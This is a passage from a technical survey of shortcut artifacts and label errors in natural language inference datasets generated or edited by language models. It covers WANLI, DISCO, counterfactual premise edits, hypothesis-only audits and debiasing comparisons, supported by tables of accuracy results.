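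The human labels contain some noise as well. When two workers disagreed about an unrevised example, Liu and colleagues chose one of their labels at random. Many of these cases have no clear answer. One example pairs the premise that violent crime has dropped by "almost half" with the hypothesis that it has not dropped by half. One worker judged this an entailment and the other a contradiction.

The table gives the accuracy (%) of RoBERTa-large after training on MNLI, WANLI or both. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and FEVER-NLI is FEVER recast as NLI.

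| Test set | MNLI (393,000) | MNLI plus WANLI (496,000) | WANLI alone (103,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI Diagnostics | 68.5 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| HANS | 78.1 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| QNLI | 52.7 | 68.4 | 81.4 |
| Adversarial NLI | 32.4 | 36.8 | 41.1 |
| FEVER-NLI | 68.3 | 70.8 | 70.1 |

Models trained on WANLI did better on all of these tests than models trained on MNLI, which has about four times as many examples. On most of the tests, training on WANLI alone also worked better than training on both datasets. WANLI has weaker artifacts too, since a hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on it and 49.6% on an MNLI sample of the same size. Liu and colleagues could not afford to test the steps separately, so the gain could come from the choice of ambiguous examples, the variety of GPT-3's text, the human labels, or all three.

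The advantage does not extend to tests built from SNLI. In experiments for *DISCO*, RoBERTa-large scored 65.6% on SNLI-hard after training on WANLI alone, compared with 82.0% after training on 100,000 SNLI examples. Different labelling conventions may explain part of the gap. SNLI's annotators described a single photo, so two incompatible activities usually count as a contradiction, whereas two general statements about the world can often both be true.

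### DISCO: GPT-3 fills gaps in the premise

*DISCO* leaves the hypothesis unchanged and edits the premise. A parser divides the premise into phrases, and a program blanks out one phrase at a time. GPT-3 then fills the gap so that the new premise makes the hypothesis true, false or merely possible, depending on the requested label. In one version of the prompt, GPT-3 can use the text on both sides of the gap, which stops it from writing an ending that clashes with the rest of the sentence. Because the phrase that determines the label isn't known in advance, the program tries all of them, and filters discard the failed edits.

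Simple rules remove edits that copy the prompt, use negation words to change the label, or make the premise overlap too much with the hypothesis. A DeBERTa classifier then measures how much each edit raised the probability of the requested label. The finished dataset has 75,000 examples, based on SNLI pairs that were ambiguous for a classifier.

Three annotators labelled each of 510 sampled examples without seeing the original pair. Their majority label matched the requested label in 83.1% of cases. The rate was 82.6% in the same check of the human edits from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, so the automatic labels were about as reliable as human editors' labels.

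Most of *DISCO*'s errors changed the label to the wrong one. When *DISCO* used GPT-3 to turn entailments into contradictions, 98% of the edited pairs were no longer entailments, but only 79% were contradictions. GPT-3 did worse than people only when the target label was contradiction, which is consistent with the shortage of contradictions in WANLI.

The next table compares RoBERTa-large models trained on different data. The stress tests add distracting text, spelling errors and similar changes. The last column gives the consistency score (%) on human-edited pairs, and the others give accuracy (%).

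| Training data | Examples | SNLI-hard | HANS | Stress tests | MNLI-hard, matched | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of SNLI | 100,000 | 82.0 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 78.0 | 59.1 |
| Part of SNLI plus human edits | 108,330 | 82.8 | 65.5 | 71.3 | 79.0 | 63.6 |
| Part of SNLI plus *DISCO* | 165,418 | 84.1 | 70.1 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 64.1 |
| *DISCO* alone | 75,000 | 83.5 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 79.2 | 66.5 |
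| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 82.2 | 73.1 | 72.4 | 78.5 | not reported |
| All of SNLI plus Z-Aug | 1,142,475 | 84.1 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 80.0 | not reported |

The full SNLI training set is a useful control for size. Training on it gave a higher HANS score than either of the *DISCO* models in the table, so the improvement on HANS from 65.8% to 70.1% is no evidence that edits work better than additional ordinary data. *DISCO* beat the full SNLI set on the other three accuracy tests, so the content of the examples must matter for those. It also matched or beat Z-Aug on these tests with far fewer examples.

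Adding *DISCO* to WANLI reduced much of WANLI's weakness on SNLI-style text. Accuracy on SNLI-hard rose from 65.6% to 82.8%, and consistency on the human-edited pairs from 30.5% to 64.9%. On contrastive pairs built from WANLI's own test set, consistency barely changed, from 42.1% to 42.8%. The edits evidently helped the model handle contrasts in SNLI-style text but did not make it more consistent elsewhere.

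Part of *DISCO*'s benefit may come from DeBERTa, the strong NLI model used to filter its examples. Like Wu and colleagues' confidence filter, this filter passes the model's judgements on to the training data. The experiments did not include other examples that had passed the same filter, so they do not isolate its effect.

### Aiming the edits at known artifacts

*DISCO* chooses examples by how ambiguous they are, regardless of which artifacts they contain. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, instead began by listing two-word phrases that predict a label in SNLI. The score for a phrase w and a label l is

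LF-LMI(w, l) = log count(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) ).

This is the local mutual information that Schuster and colleagues used for FEVER, except that it uses the logarithm of the phrase's count instead of its frequency. The logarithm reduces the weight given to very common phrases. "In the" occurs 33,127 times in SNLI's hypotheses, 42% of them in contradictions, while "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions. The original measure ranks "in the" first for contradiction and "nobody is" sixth. With the logarithm, "nobody is" ranks first with a score of 8.3, and "in the" scores about 2.2. Each of the new top 15 phrases occurs in contradictions at least 83% of the time.

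Román Jaimes treats phrases such as "in the" as noise, but the z-statistic of "in the" for contradiction is about 33, far above the cutoff of 5. Models can learn even slight correlations like this one. The log-frequency score therefore finds obvious artifacts well but misses many subtler ones.

A high score also doesn't prove that the classifier uses a phrase. Ravuru and Srivastava's system includes a preliminary check for this that would be easy to add. Among examples that don't have the label associated with a pattern, it measures whether the classifier wrongly predicts that label more often when the pattern is present than when it is absent. If the classifier doesn't, the pattern needs no edits.

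For the training data, Román Jaimes sampled 14,631 SNLI pairs containing the 20 highest-scoring phrases. GPT-5-mini then made a small change to each premise and left the hypothesis unchanged. Entailments became contradictions and vice versa, while half of the neutral pairs became entailments and half became contradictions.

The original premise entailed the hypothesis "The boys are outside", so GPT-5-mini moved the two boys' trampoline inside to make the hypothesis false. SNLI hypotheses containing "tall human" are almost always neutral, because annotators often added a height that the caption did not mention. To make "A tall human standing" an entailment, GPT-5-mini added "tall" to the premise's description of the man. The phrase now occurs with two labels, and only the premise shows which is correct. CrossAug's changed evidence works the same way, but GPT-5-mini can rewrite a scene even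 when the premise contains none of the hypothesis's words.

### Agreement between the judges

An edited pair was kept only if two language models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both judged that the change was small, the new premise sounded natural and the new label was right. Román Jaimes also checked the validation pairs by hand but gives no error rate for them or for the training pairs.

Requiring agreement helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If each judge accepts 20% of the wrongly labelled edits, 4% pass both judges when their mistakes are independent, but 20% pass when their mistakes are the same. GPT-5-mini both wrote and judged the edits, so it may have approved some wrong labels because of the same errors that produced them.

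Ravuru and Srivastava avoided this by having GPT-4o write their edits and Qwen3-32B, from another developer, judge them. They chose Qwen3-32B after testing six models on 1,350 examples from ChaosNLI, a set of NLI pairs on which people often disagree. It matched the majority human label on 80.3% of them. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary pairs, but edits that change a label often fall near the boundary between neutral and contradiction, where people also disagree.

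Román Jaimes's instructions to the judges may move the boundary between neutral and contradiction. The judges had to treat the new premise as a complete description of the scene and assume that any person, object or animal it left out did not exist. SNLI's example of the puppies running to catch a stick is neutral because the premise doesn't mention a stick. Under the judges' rule, the scene has no stick, so the pair would be a contradiction. An edit intended as a contradiction could therefore pass both judges when SNLI's annotators would have called it neutral.

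### Mixing in original data to prevent forgetting

The task model was ELECTRA-Small, a compact classifier that Román Jaimes first trained on all of SNLI. Further training on a narrow set of new examples can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses skills it learned earlier. To prevent this, each of three further rounds of training combined the same 29,262 originals and edited copies with a new random sample of 29,262 other SNLI examples. The learning rate was also a fiftieth of that used in the first stage, so each step changed the model much less.

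| Further training | SNLI accuracy (%) | Accuracy on contrastive pairs (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| New pairs only | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| New pairs mixed with SNLI | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

The new pairs raised consistency by 17.5 points with or without mixing. SNLI accuracy fell by 1.0 point with mixing and by 5.3 points without it. Without mixing, the drop in accuracy grew steadily as Román Jaimes added more new pairs.

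In nearly every pair the original model failed, it got exactly one member right, as a model would if it answered from the hypothesis and ignored the edit. Its consistency was 63.5%, and the lowest possible at its 81.6% accuracy is 63.2%. After further training, the model failed fewer pairs but in the same way, with consistency again close to the minimum, which is 80.6% at 90.3% accuracy.

Forgetting may not fully explain the loss without mixing. Only a sixth of the new pairs are neutral, compared with a third of SNLI, so a model trained on them alone could learn to choose neutral too rarely. Mixing raises the neutral share to a quarter. A version of the new pairs with balanced labels would have separated this effect from forgetting, but Román Jaimes did not test one.

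The test pairs closely resemble the training pairs. They are 468 examples from SNLI's validation set and 468 edited copies, which Román Jaimes produced with the same scoring method, writing prompt and judges. The gain of 17.5 points is much too large to be chance, but some of it may come from the model learning how GPT-5-mini edits captions. Román Jaimes does not report results on HANS, human-edited pairs or MNLI, which would have shown how far the improvement extends, or a comparison with further training on ordinary SNLI.

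### One edited copy is not enough for three labels

After the edits, 50% of the test pairs containing "nobody is" are labelled contradiction, down from 100% in SNLI. Román Jaimes describes the artifact as neutralised, but there are three labels, so a phrase that gives no information about the label should occur with each of them a third of the time.

Suppose a phrase appears in 900 contradiction examples, 50 entailment examples and 50 neutral examples, and each example gets one edited copy. The 900 contradictions produce 900 entailments, the 50 entailments produce 50 contradictions, and the 50 neutral examples produce 25 entailments and 25 contradictions.

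| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 900 | 50 | 50 |
| Edited copies | 75 | 925 | 0 |
| Total | 975 | 975 | 50 |
| z before | 38 | −19 | −19 |
| z after | 15 | 15 | −29 |

The phrase's z for contradiction falls from 38 to 15 and its z for entailment rises from −19 to 15, so it no longer separates the two labels. This removes the most damaging part of the shortcut, but the phrase now indicates "not neutral" more strongly than before. A model that learns this pattern will mislabel neutral examples containing the phrase. The consistency test is unlikely to reveal the problem because it has few neutral examples, and each contains a phrase from the same list.

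For phrases that mostly go with neutral, by contrast, neutral remains the most common label. If 900 of 1,000 examples are neutral and the others are evenly divided, the totals are 900 neutral, 550 entailment and 550 contradiction, which gives neutral a z of 11.

Making two edited copies of each example, one for each of the other labels, would solve the problem, because the phrase in the table would then occur exactly 1,000 times with each label and every z would be zero. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's editors rewrote premises in this way. However, this approach doubles the number of edits and requires the generator to write neutral pairs, which it never does in Román Jaimes's method. Writing them may be difficult, because only 76% of attempts to turn a contradiction into a neutral pair succeeded in *DISCO*'s human check.

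Even then, the balance would apply only to the edited set. The fresh SNLI sample used in each round to prevent forgetting slightly weakens the debiasing because it brings back some of the original bias, including about 95 uses of "nobody is", all in contradictions. Filtering out fresh examples that contain any of the listed phrases would avoid this.

### Other experiments from 2026

Newer models still often seem to fail to change an NLI label on the first try. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had three open models edit SNLI examples and checked whether a BERT classifier changed its answer. With a direct prompt, 31% to 45% of edits to the premise changed BERT's answer, depending on the model. *iFlip* returns failed edits to the model that wrote them with feedback, such as BERT's confidence in its answer, for up to five further attempts. The best kind of feedback raised the success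 rate to between 59% and 66%, compared with at least 98% for film reviews.

These rates depend heavily on the classifier. Direct edits by Llama-3.3-70B changed RoBERTa's answer in 76% of cases and BERT's in 40%, so many of the apparent failures may have been BERT's errors. Edits that Llama had revised to change BERT's answer changed RoBERTa's less often than the direct edits did, in at most 67% of cases. A generator that revises an example until a particular classifier predicts the intended label may get that prediction without making the label correct. Confidence filters have the same problem, but repeated revision gives the generator more chances to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

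Wang and colleagues then trained classifiers on SNLI examples edited by OLMo2-7B, the smallest of the three generators. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy (%) on ordinary SNLI and on human-edited examples. The premise columns are for models trained on edited premises, and the hypothesis columns are for models trained on edited hypotheses.

| Edits added | Premise: SNLI | Premise: human-edited test | Hypothesis: SNLI | Hypothesis: human-edited test |
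|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9 | 33.4 | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| By people | 42.3 | 50.9 | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| By OLMo2, direct prompt | 36.9 | 35.4 | 40.3 | 37.6 |
| By OLMo2, with confidence feedback | 38.5 | 33.0 | 44.1 | 36.9 |

Human edits improved all four scores, but neither kind of OLMo2 premise edit improved accuracy on ordinary SNLI. The baseline was close to the 33% expected from guessing, so these classifiers had barely learned the task, and the results may not apply to a well-trained model. The results do show that keeping the hypothesis fixed is not enough on its own to improve accuracy. Román Jaimes used a stronger generator, judges that had not learned the task from SNLI alone, and a task model that already scored 89.4%. Any of these differences could explain the better outcome.

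A related study, *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, found small gains in English and losses in some other languages. It trained a multilingual BERT on examples from XNLI, a translated version of MNLI. Adding edits by three language models to the English training data raised English accuracy from 68.7% to between 69.9% and 71.7%, but Arabic accuracy fell from 60.1% to as low as 55.0%. Training on examples and edits in all six languages worked better, though Swahili accuracy still fell by up to 3.8 points.

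The researchers attribute the limited gains partly to wrong labels. One common failure was adding "not" to a sentence without changing its relation to the other text. Such edits are harmful because their labels are wrong and because they add more negations to the data, often with the label that negation already predicts. The generators also sometimes returned the original text unchanged or wrote in the wrong language, and removing these outputs improved overall accuracy. *Macro* (2026) found a similar dependence on edit quality in topic classification, where directly prompted edits lowered accuracy on two datasets and edits from a generator trained for the purpose raised it.

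These methods all change the label, but *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) uses variants of MNLI examples that keep the label and alter word overlap, negation, sentence length or grammatical voice. It discards any variant whose label no longer fits, and uses the rest to train a smaller language model to imitate a larger one. Edits that keep the label avoid the difficulty of turning neutral examples into contradictions or the reverse, but they don't all counter a shortcut equally well. For example, adding a negation to an entailment without changing its meaning supplies a counter-example to the shortcut that links negation with contradiction, whereas removing "nobody" from a contradiction leaves the original sentence in the data with the same label.

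## Audits of generated datasets for inherited bias and wrong labels

An audit examines the generated text itself, without first training a task model on it. It can measure how much a hypothesis or claim alone reveals about its label, and how often the labels are right. Wu and colleagues' z-filter served as a simple audit when it rejected about 85% of the text from a generator trained on SNLI. Artifacts were unsurprising given that training, but prompted models don't need it, so whether their text also contains artifacts is an open question.

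### Giving language models the SNLI instructions

For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had four models from 2023 write hypotheses in place of SNLI's crowd workers. GPT-4, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and PaLM 2 received the workers' original instructions, including the example about two dogs, plus a request for a fixed output format. Each model wrote three hypotheses, one per label, for a third of the captions in SNLI's training set, producing 133,629 training pairs per model. Proebsting and Poliak did not filter the output.

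They then checked the labels of 300 pairs from each source by hand. They dropped PaLM 2 because they agreed with fewer than 80% of its labels, and trained hypothesis-only BERT classifiers on the data from the other sources. The table gives both results in percent.

| Writer of the hypotheses | Labels judged correct | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Hypothesis-only BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
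| GPT-4 | 94.3 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 96 |
| SNLI workers | 92.7 | 87 | 95 | 96 | 72 |
| Llama 2 | 89.7 | 73 | 98 | 98 | 91 |
| Mistral | 83.7 | 70 | 91 | 90 | 86 |
| PaLM 2 | 77.0 | 62 | 90 | 79 | not tested |

GPT-4's labels were about as accurate as SNLI's, with a difference of five pairs out of 300. But the labels could be predicted from GPT-4's hypotheses alone 96% of the time. Checking labels therefore can't replace the z-statistic, which detects artifacts but not wrong labels.

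For the caption "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", GPT-4 wrote the contradiction "Two women are swimming in a pool". The label is correct, but with a different subject the sentence would contradict almost any caption about people on dry land. Stock phrases like this keep the labels accurate but make them easy to predict without reading the caption.

Agreement was lower for entailments than overall. Proebsting and Poliak disagreed with the labels on 16% of GPT-4's entailments and 30% of Mistral's, although both models did well on neutral pairs. These labels were still much more reliable than those in G-DAug's commonsense dataset, where annotators had to correct the answer options in over half of the acceptable questions.

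### Give-away words

Proebsting and Poliak called a word a give-away if at least 80% of its uses occurred with one label. The table shows the most frequent give-away for each label, the percentage of its uses that occurred with that label, and its total number of uses. Capitalised and lowercase forms count as different words.

| Writer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | "Humans" (95% of 128) | "tall" (85% of 418) | "sleeping" (84% of 1,747) |
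| Llama 2 | "person" (81% of 22,264) | "Someone" (100% of 4,092) | "celebrity" (92% of 2,359) |
| Mistral | "There" (99% of 16,707) | "be" (97% of 5,154) | "The" (81% of 38,491) |
| GPT-4 | "person" (85% of 11,764) | "to" (85% of 7,087) | "swimming" (92% of 16,281) |

The models used much the same strategies as the crowd workers. They made entailments vaguer with words like "person" and "activity", and added purposes or relationships that the caption didn't state to neutral hypotheses ("practicing", "friends"). For contradictions, they often named an activity incompatible with the one in the caption.

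The main difference from SNLI is that the generated datasets repeat the same words and phrases more often. "Swimming" appears in about a third of GPT-4's contradictions, while "sleeping" appears in about 3% of SNLI's. In datasets of the same size, "swimming" would have a z of about 160 for contradiction and "sleeping" a z of about 45. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often.

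A few words are enough to predict most labels in the generated datasets. Proebsting and Poliak trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which weigh each word separately and ignore word order, on only the ten most informative words in each dataset. The classifiers scored above 60% on the text generated by every model, but on SNLI they barely beat guessing the most common label.

Part of the reason may be that thousands of people wrote SNLI, while a single model produced each generated dataset. SNLI's workers also had written advice not to keep reusing the same sentence. A model given each caption in a separate prompt can't follow that advice, because it has no record of its earlier answers.

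### Copying, shared instructions and the models' own habits

Proebsting and Poliak also tested each classifier on the other datasets. The numbers below are accuracies (%) for hypothesis-only BERT from an earlier version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak (2024), *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*.

| Trained on | SNLI | Llama 2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
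|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The classifier trained on SNLI was more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI's own. SNLI's shortcuts appeared more consistently in GPT-4's hypotheses than in those written by people, and debiasing needs the opposite. Adding an equal amount of GPT-4's text to SNLI would raise this classifier's accuracy on the combined data to about 80%, from 72% on SNLI alone. Adding the same amount of text in which SNLI's cues had no relation to the label would lower it to about 53%.

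One possible explanation is that GPT-4 saw SNLI during pretraining and copied from it. To test this, Proebsting and Poliak compared each generated hypothesis with the human one for the same caption and label. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The averages ranged from 0.19 for Llama 2 to 0.25 for PaLM 2, with GPT-4 at 0.20.

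For the premise about the hikers, an SNLI worker wrote "There are two women in the living room". That sentence and GPT-4's sentence about the pool share four of their eleven distinct words, a similarity of 0.36. This is well above the average even though neither sentence is a copy of the other, so GPT-4 can't often have copied the matching SNLI hypotheses word for word.

Low overlap with SNLI does not rule out paraphrasing, although Proebsting and Poliak saw no sign of it when they read thousands of examples. A model could also have reused a hypothesis from a different caption, which the comparison would miss because it covers only hypotheses written for the same caption. Most importantly, a model could have learned from SNLI that false captions tend to name an incompatible activity, then written new sentences that follow this pattern. Proebsting and Poliak had hoped to check for SNLI in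 the training data of models whose data is public, but the ones they tried could not write accurate entailments.

The shared instructions could also produce similar artifacts in SNLI and GPT-4's dataset, even if GPT-4 had never seen SNLI. "There" and "outdoors" both come from the instructions' example "There are animals outdoors". "Outdoors" is a give-away for entailment in all three generated datasets, and "There" is one in two of them. Mistral's give-aways for contradiction include "The", "sitting" and "couch", all from the example "The pets are sitting on a couch". SNLI's workers read the same example, and "couch" is also a give-away in their contradictions.

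Other phrases seem to come from the models themselves. The instructions do not mention swimming, celebrities or autographs, and none of these is among SNLI's ten most frequent give-aways for contradiction. In the table of accuracies, every classifier trained on a model's text did best on text from that same model, which also suggests that some give-aways are specific to each model. But each model received only one set of instructions, so the experiment can't show how much each source contributed. Changing the example while keeping the captions would show which give-aways came from the example.

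A repeated phrase in generated text is an artifact only if it helps predict the label. "Swimming" is a problem because GPT-4 used it mainly for contradictions. In *SynthLLM*, Panahi, Kelleher and Nedumpozhimana used mT5, a multilingual version of T5, to write Farsi hypotheses by summarising news text. Over 90% of the summaries began with the name of a news agency, even when the original did not mention one. The researchers attributed this to the journalism in the model's training data and deleted the openings. Such an opening would reveal nothing about the label if it appeared equally often with every label.

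### Audits that can miss a generator's artifacts

The same table shows a weakness in audits that train on one dataset and test on another. The SNLI-trained classifier scored 65% on Mistral's text, while one trained on Mistral's text scored 86%. An audit with only the SNLI classifier would have missed the artifacts that account for this 21-point difference.

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* reports a rare audit of generated fact-verification data, in which claim-only classifiers trained on generated claims scored close to chance on SciFact's human-written claims. That result doesn't rule out strong artifacts in the generated claims, because the classifier trained on Mistral's hypotheses scored 86% on those hypotheses but only 51% on SNLI's. To detect such artifacts, the audit would have to train and test on separate parts of the generated claims.

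*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) has the same limitation but tests new premises. These were Wikipedia sentences, excluding any that shared a run of 13 words with the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an open language model. The study paired the premises with two sets of hypotheses, one in MNLI's style and one designed to avoid known cues. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 54.3% on MNLI itself, 65.5% on the MNLI-style hypotheses and 41.9% on the cue-free ones. Negation words appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones.

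The 65.5% can't come from copying MNLI hypotheses, because MNLI has none for these premises. But the style was deliberate, so the result doesn't show that a model would produce it without being asked to. The 41.9% shows that careful design can remove much of what an MNLI classifier relies on, though a classifier trained on the cue-free hypotheses might still learn other patterns.

### Prompts meant to prevent artifacts

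Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, describe how changes to a prompt traded wrong labels for artifacts. Their dataset, INLI, has a fourth label for implied entailments. If someone answers a party invitation with "I am too tired", for instance, the reply implies that they would rather not go. Gemini-Pro, a Google model, wrote the hypotheses, and the researchers revised its instructions in several steps:

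1. Separate prompts for each label produced many wrong labels, such as neutral hypotheses intended as contradictions.
2. Asking the model to justify each hypothesis made the labels more accurate, but nearly every contradiction now contained a negation, and neutral hypotheses were much shorter than the rest.
3. Writing all the hypotheses at once evened out their length and structure. Differences in vocabulary remained, and neutral hypotheses tended to be outlandish.
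4. In the final version, Gemini-Pro started from the implied entailment and changed only the words needed for each other label. It then paraphrased most of the results.

Three annotators labelled each of 200 INLI pairs, and their majority agreed with the intended label in 93.5% of cases. A hypothesis-only T5-XXL classifier scored 59.5% on INLI, while the same kind of classifier scored 70.9% on SNLI and 64.2% on MNLI. Havaldar and colleagues consider the lower score a sign of minimal artifacts. But guessing gives only 25% on INLI, which has four equally common labels, and about 33% on SNLI and MNLI, which have three. The classifier's margin over chance on INLI, about 34 points, is between its margins on MNLI and SNLI, both of which have well-known artifacts.

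The strength of the classifier also affects these scores. On MNLI, T5-XXL scored about 10 points higher than the fastText classifier that Gururangan and colleagues used in 2018. A low score may mean only that a simple classifier missed patterns a larger one could use.

GPT-5.2, a much newer model, still needed explicit rules against familiar artifacts. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used it to write examples about Southeast Asian culture. In a pilot of 2,400 pairs, words such as "might", "perhaps" and "likely" were associated with the neutral label, much as "may" and "could" had been in Mistral's text. The researchers banned hedging words in neutral hypotheses and simple negation in contradictions. They also limited word overlap in entailments and kept the lengths of the three hypotheses for each premise within four words of each other.

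They then kept only examples that both a word-counting classifier and DeBERTa got wrong, and had GPT-5.2 rewrite the others. Only 2% of 23,712 examples passed in the first round, partly because the filter rejected everything DeBERTa could solve, including examples it solved by using both texts properly.

Some cues remained after filtering. A rule that used only word overlap, labelling pairs with the highest overlap as entailment and those with the lowest as neutral, had an F1 score of 57% before filtering and 54% afterwards on the dataset's standard portion. The score of a similar rule based on hypothesis length fell from 51% to 39% on the standard portion but rose to 54% on the harder portion. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the rise to the harder portion's larger share of entailments.

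Their hypothesis-only test gave F1 scores between 21% and 29%, below the 33% expected from random guessing, and they conclude that the data contain no simple artifacts. The test is weaker evidence than it looks, because they prompted two versions of Gemma 3, an open Google model, without training either on the dataset. Without training or examples in the prompt, a model cannot learn which words go with which labels in this data. A model that doesn't see the premise can also easily score below chance. For example, one that answers "neutral" every time would have an average F1 of about 17% on balanced labels. Training a classifier on part of the data would be a fairer test.

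*Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) combines similar controls with human checking. The language model Snowflake Arctic wrote Turkish hypotheses, and the researchers balanced word overlap across labels and capped the number of contradictions with obvious negation. Annotators could correct a label or discard a pair, but not rewrite its content. That restriction is sensible because workers in WANLI's trials reintroduced familiar artifacts when they had more freedom to revise.

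### Wrong labels beyond photo captions

GPT-4 is less accurate on some subjects than on photo captions. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), GPT-4 wrote entailed, neutral and contradictory hypotheses for mathematical sentences. It later labelled the pairs too, and of those it had written to be neutral, it labelled 41.4% as entailment. On captions, Proebsting and Poliak had agreed with 99% of its neutral labels.

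GPT-4 may have been wrong either time, so the 41.4% is not an error rate. Neutral hypotheses are probably harder to write in mathematics, where a true statement about the same objects often follows from their definitions. For a photo caption, the writer only needs to mention something the photo might not show.

When writing and labelling are separate steps, the writing model doesn't have to produce text to fit a requested label, but the data depends on the labeller. Panahi and colleagues first tested three labelling models on human-labelled Farsi data, where GPT-4o-mini scored 77%, Aya-23-35B 75% and a DeBERTa model 74%. All three then labelled the same 49,995 generated pairs, chosen so that GPT-4o-mini's labels were balanced. GPT-4o-mini labelled 16,665 pairs as contradictions and Aya only 7,997, so Aya must have given a different label to at least 52% of GPT-4o-mini's contradictions, despite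 the two models' similar accuracy on the human-labelled data.

Human checks of the newer datasets still find errors. Native speakers changed 8.89% of the labels in Chomphooyod and colleagues' data. The filter used to build that dataset may have raised the rate, because it keeps examples that a classifier appears to get wrong, including those where the classifier is right and the assigned label is wrong. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, volunteers agreed with 85.6% of the intended labels they checked. None was a native English speaker, and they spent a median of 21 seconds on each pair, so some of the disagreements may be their own mistakes.

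### Social bias

Proebsting and Poliak also looked for social stereotypes and found gender associations like those in SNLI. In GPT-4's hypotheses, "woman" occurred unusually often with "ballgown" and "oven", and "man" with "suit" and "mowing". Racial associations were less clear, perhaps because race or ethnicity came up much less often in the models' hypotheses than in those written by SNLI's workers.

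Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, studied how training on socially biased text affects models. Their experiments concern gender and culture, not label shortcuts, and they deliberately biased most of the generated data. After training on a mixture of real and biased biographies, Llama-3.1-8B became better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both men and women, with a larger increase for men.

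In a larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the salary effect reversed, and recommended salaries rose for women and fell for men. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier fairness training may explain the reversal. Bias in generated text can thus affect a model trained on it, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict from the text alone.

### An available shortcut may go unused

A hypothesis-only score of 96% shows that GPT-4's text contains label artifacts that a model could exploit, but a full NLI model also sees the premise and may use it. Proebsting and Poliak acknowledge this, citing 2022 work by Srikanth and Rudinger, who found that NLI models used the premise even when they could have done well without it. Proebsting and Poliak did not train a full NLI model on their generated pairs.

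In training experiments, Wu and colleagues and Zhang and Pavlick both found little extra harm from adding biased generated text, but their task models also learned from human-written data with similar artifacts. "Swimming" appears in a third of all contradictions in GPT-4's pairs, so a model trained only on those pairs might rely on the word much more. Researchers could test this by giving such a model premises about people swimming in a pool, with the hypothesis "People are swimming in a pool", and counting how often it predicts "contradiction".

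## Comparisons with other remedies and tests on larger models

An augmentation method can reduce its target bias and still be a poor choice if a change to training works better or if the method makes another bias worse. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) examined both possibilities with BERT-base trained on MNLI.

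They applied re-weighting and product of experts (PoE) to three shortcuts: word overlap, cues in the hypothesis and sentence length. They also tried four simple augmentations, each of which doubled the training set. One swaps the premise and hypothesis. Two replace words in the hypothesis, either with synonyms or with words that BERT predicts in their place. The last paraphrases the hypothesis by translating it into German and back.

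The table gives accuracy (%), except in the column for other NLI datasets, which gives the average score on four of them. The "misleading words" column covers MNLI examples whose wording suggests the wrong label.

| Method | HANS | SNLI-hard | Misleading words | Other NLI datasets | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 58.0 | 83.5 |
| PoE, word overlap | 71.0 | 71.4 | 70.1 | 56.6 | 82.8 |
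| PoE, hypothesis cues | 63.8 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| PoE, sentence length | 59.5 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 57.5 | 80.9 |
| PoE, all three | 61.5 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 55.9 | 81.2 |
| Three re-weighted models combined | 72.5 | 72.6 | 73.9 | 58.1 | 84.5 |
| Swapped texts | 63.5 | 71.7 | 72.8 | 57.6 | 83.7 |
| Synonyms | 62.4 | 69.8 | 72.0 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| Predicted words | 64.4 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 57.7 | 83.6 |
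| Paraphrases | 66.5 | 72.1 | 74.6 | 57.7 | 83.7 |

PoE against word overlap raised the HANS score by 7.2 points but lowered the scores on both tests for hypothesis cues. PoE against hypothesis cues didn't improve even those scores, although re-weighting for the same bias raised them slightly, to 72.6% and 74.7%. Correcting for sentence length made BERT worse on HANS.

Correcting for all three biases in a single PoE model lowered every score in the table. Training three re-weighted models separately and combining their predictions worked much better, but it triples the computation needed for each prediction. Combining models also often raises accuracy even without debiasing. The study does not report results for a combination of three ordinary BERT models, which would have shown how much of the gain came from debiasing.

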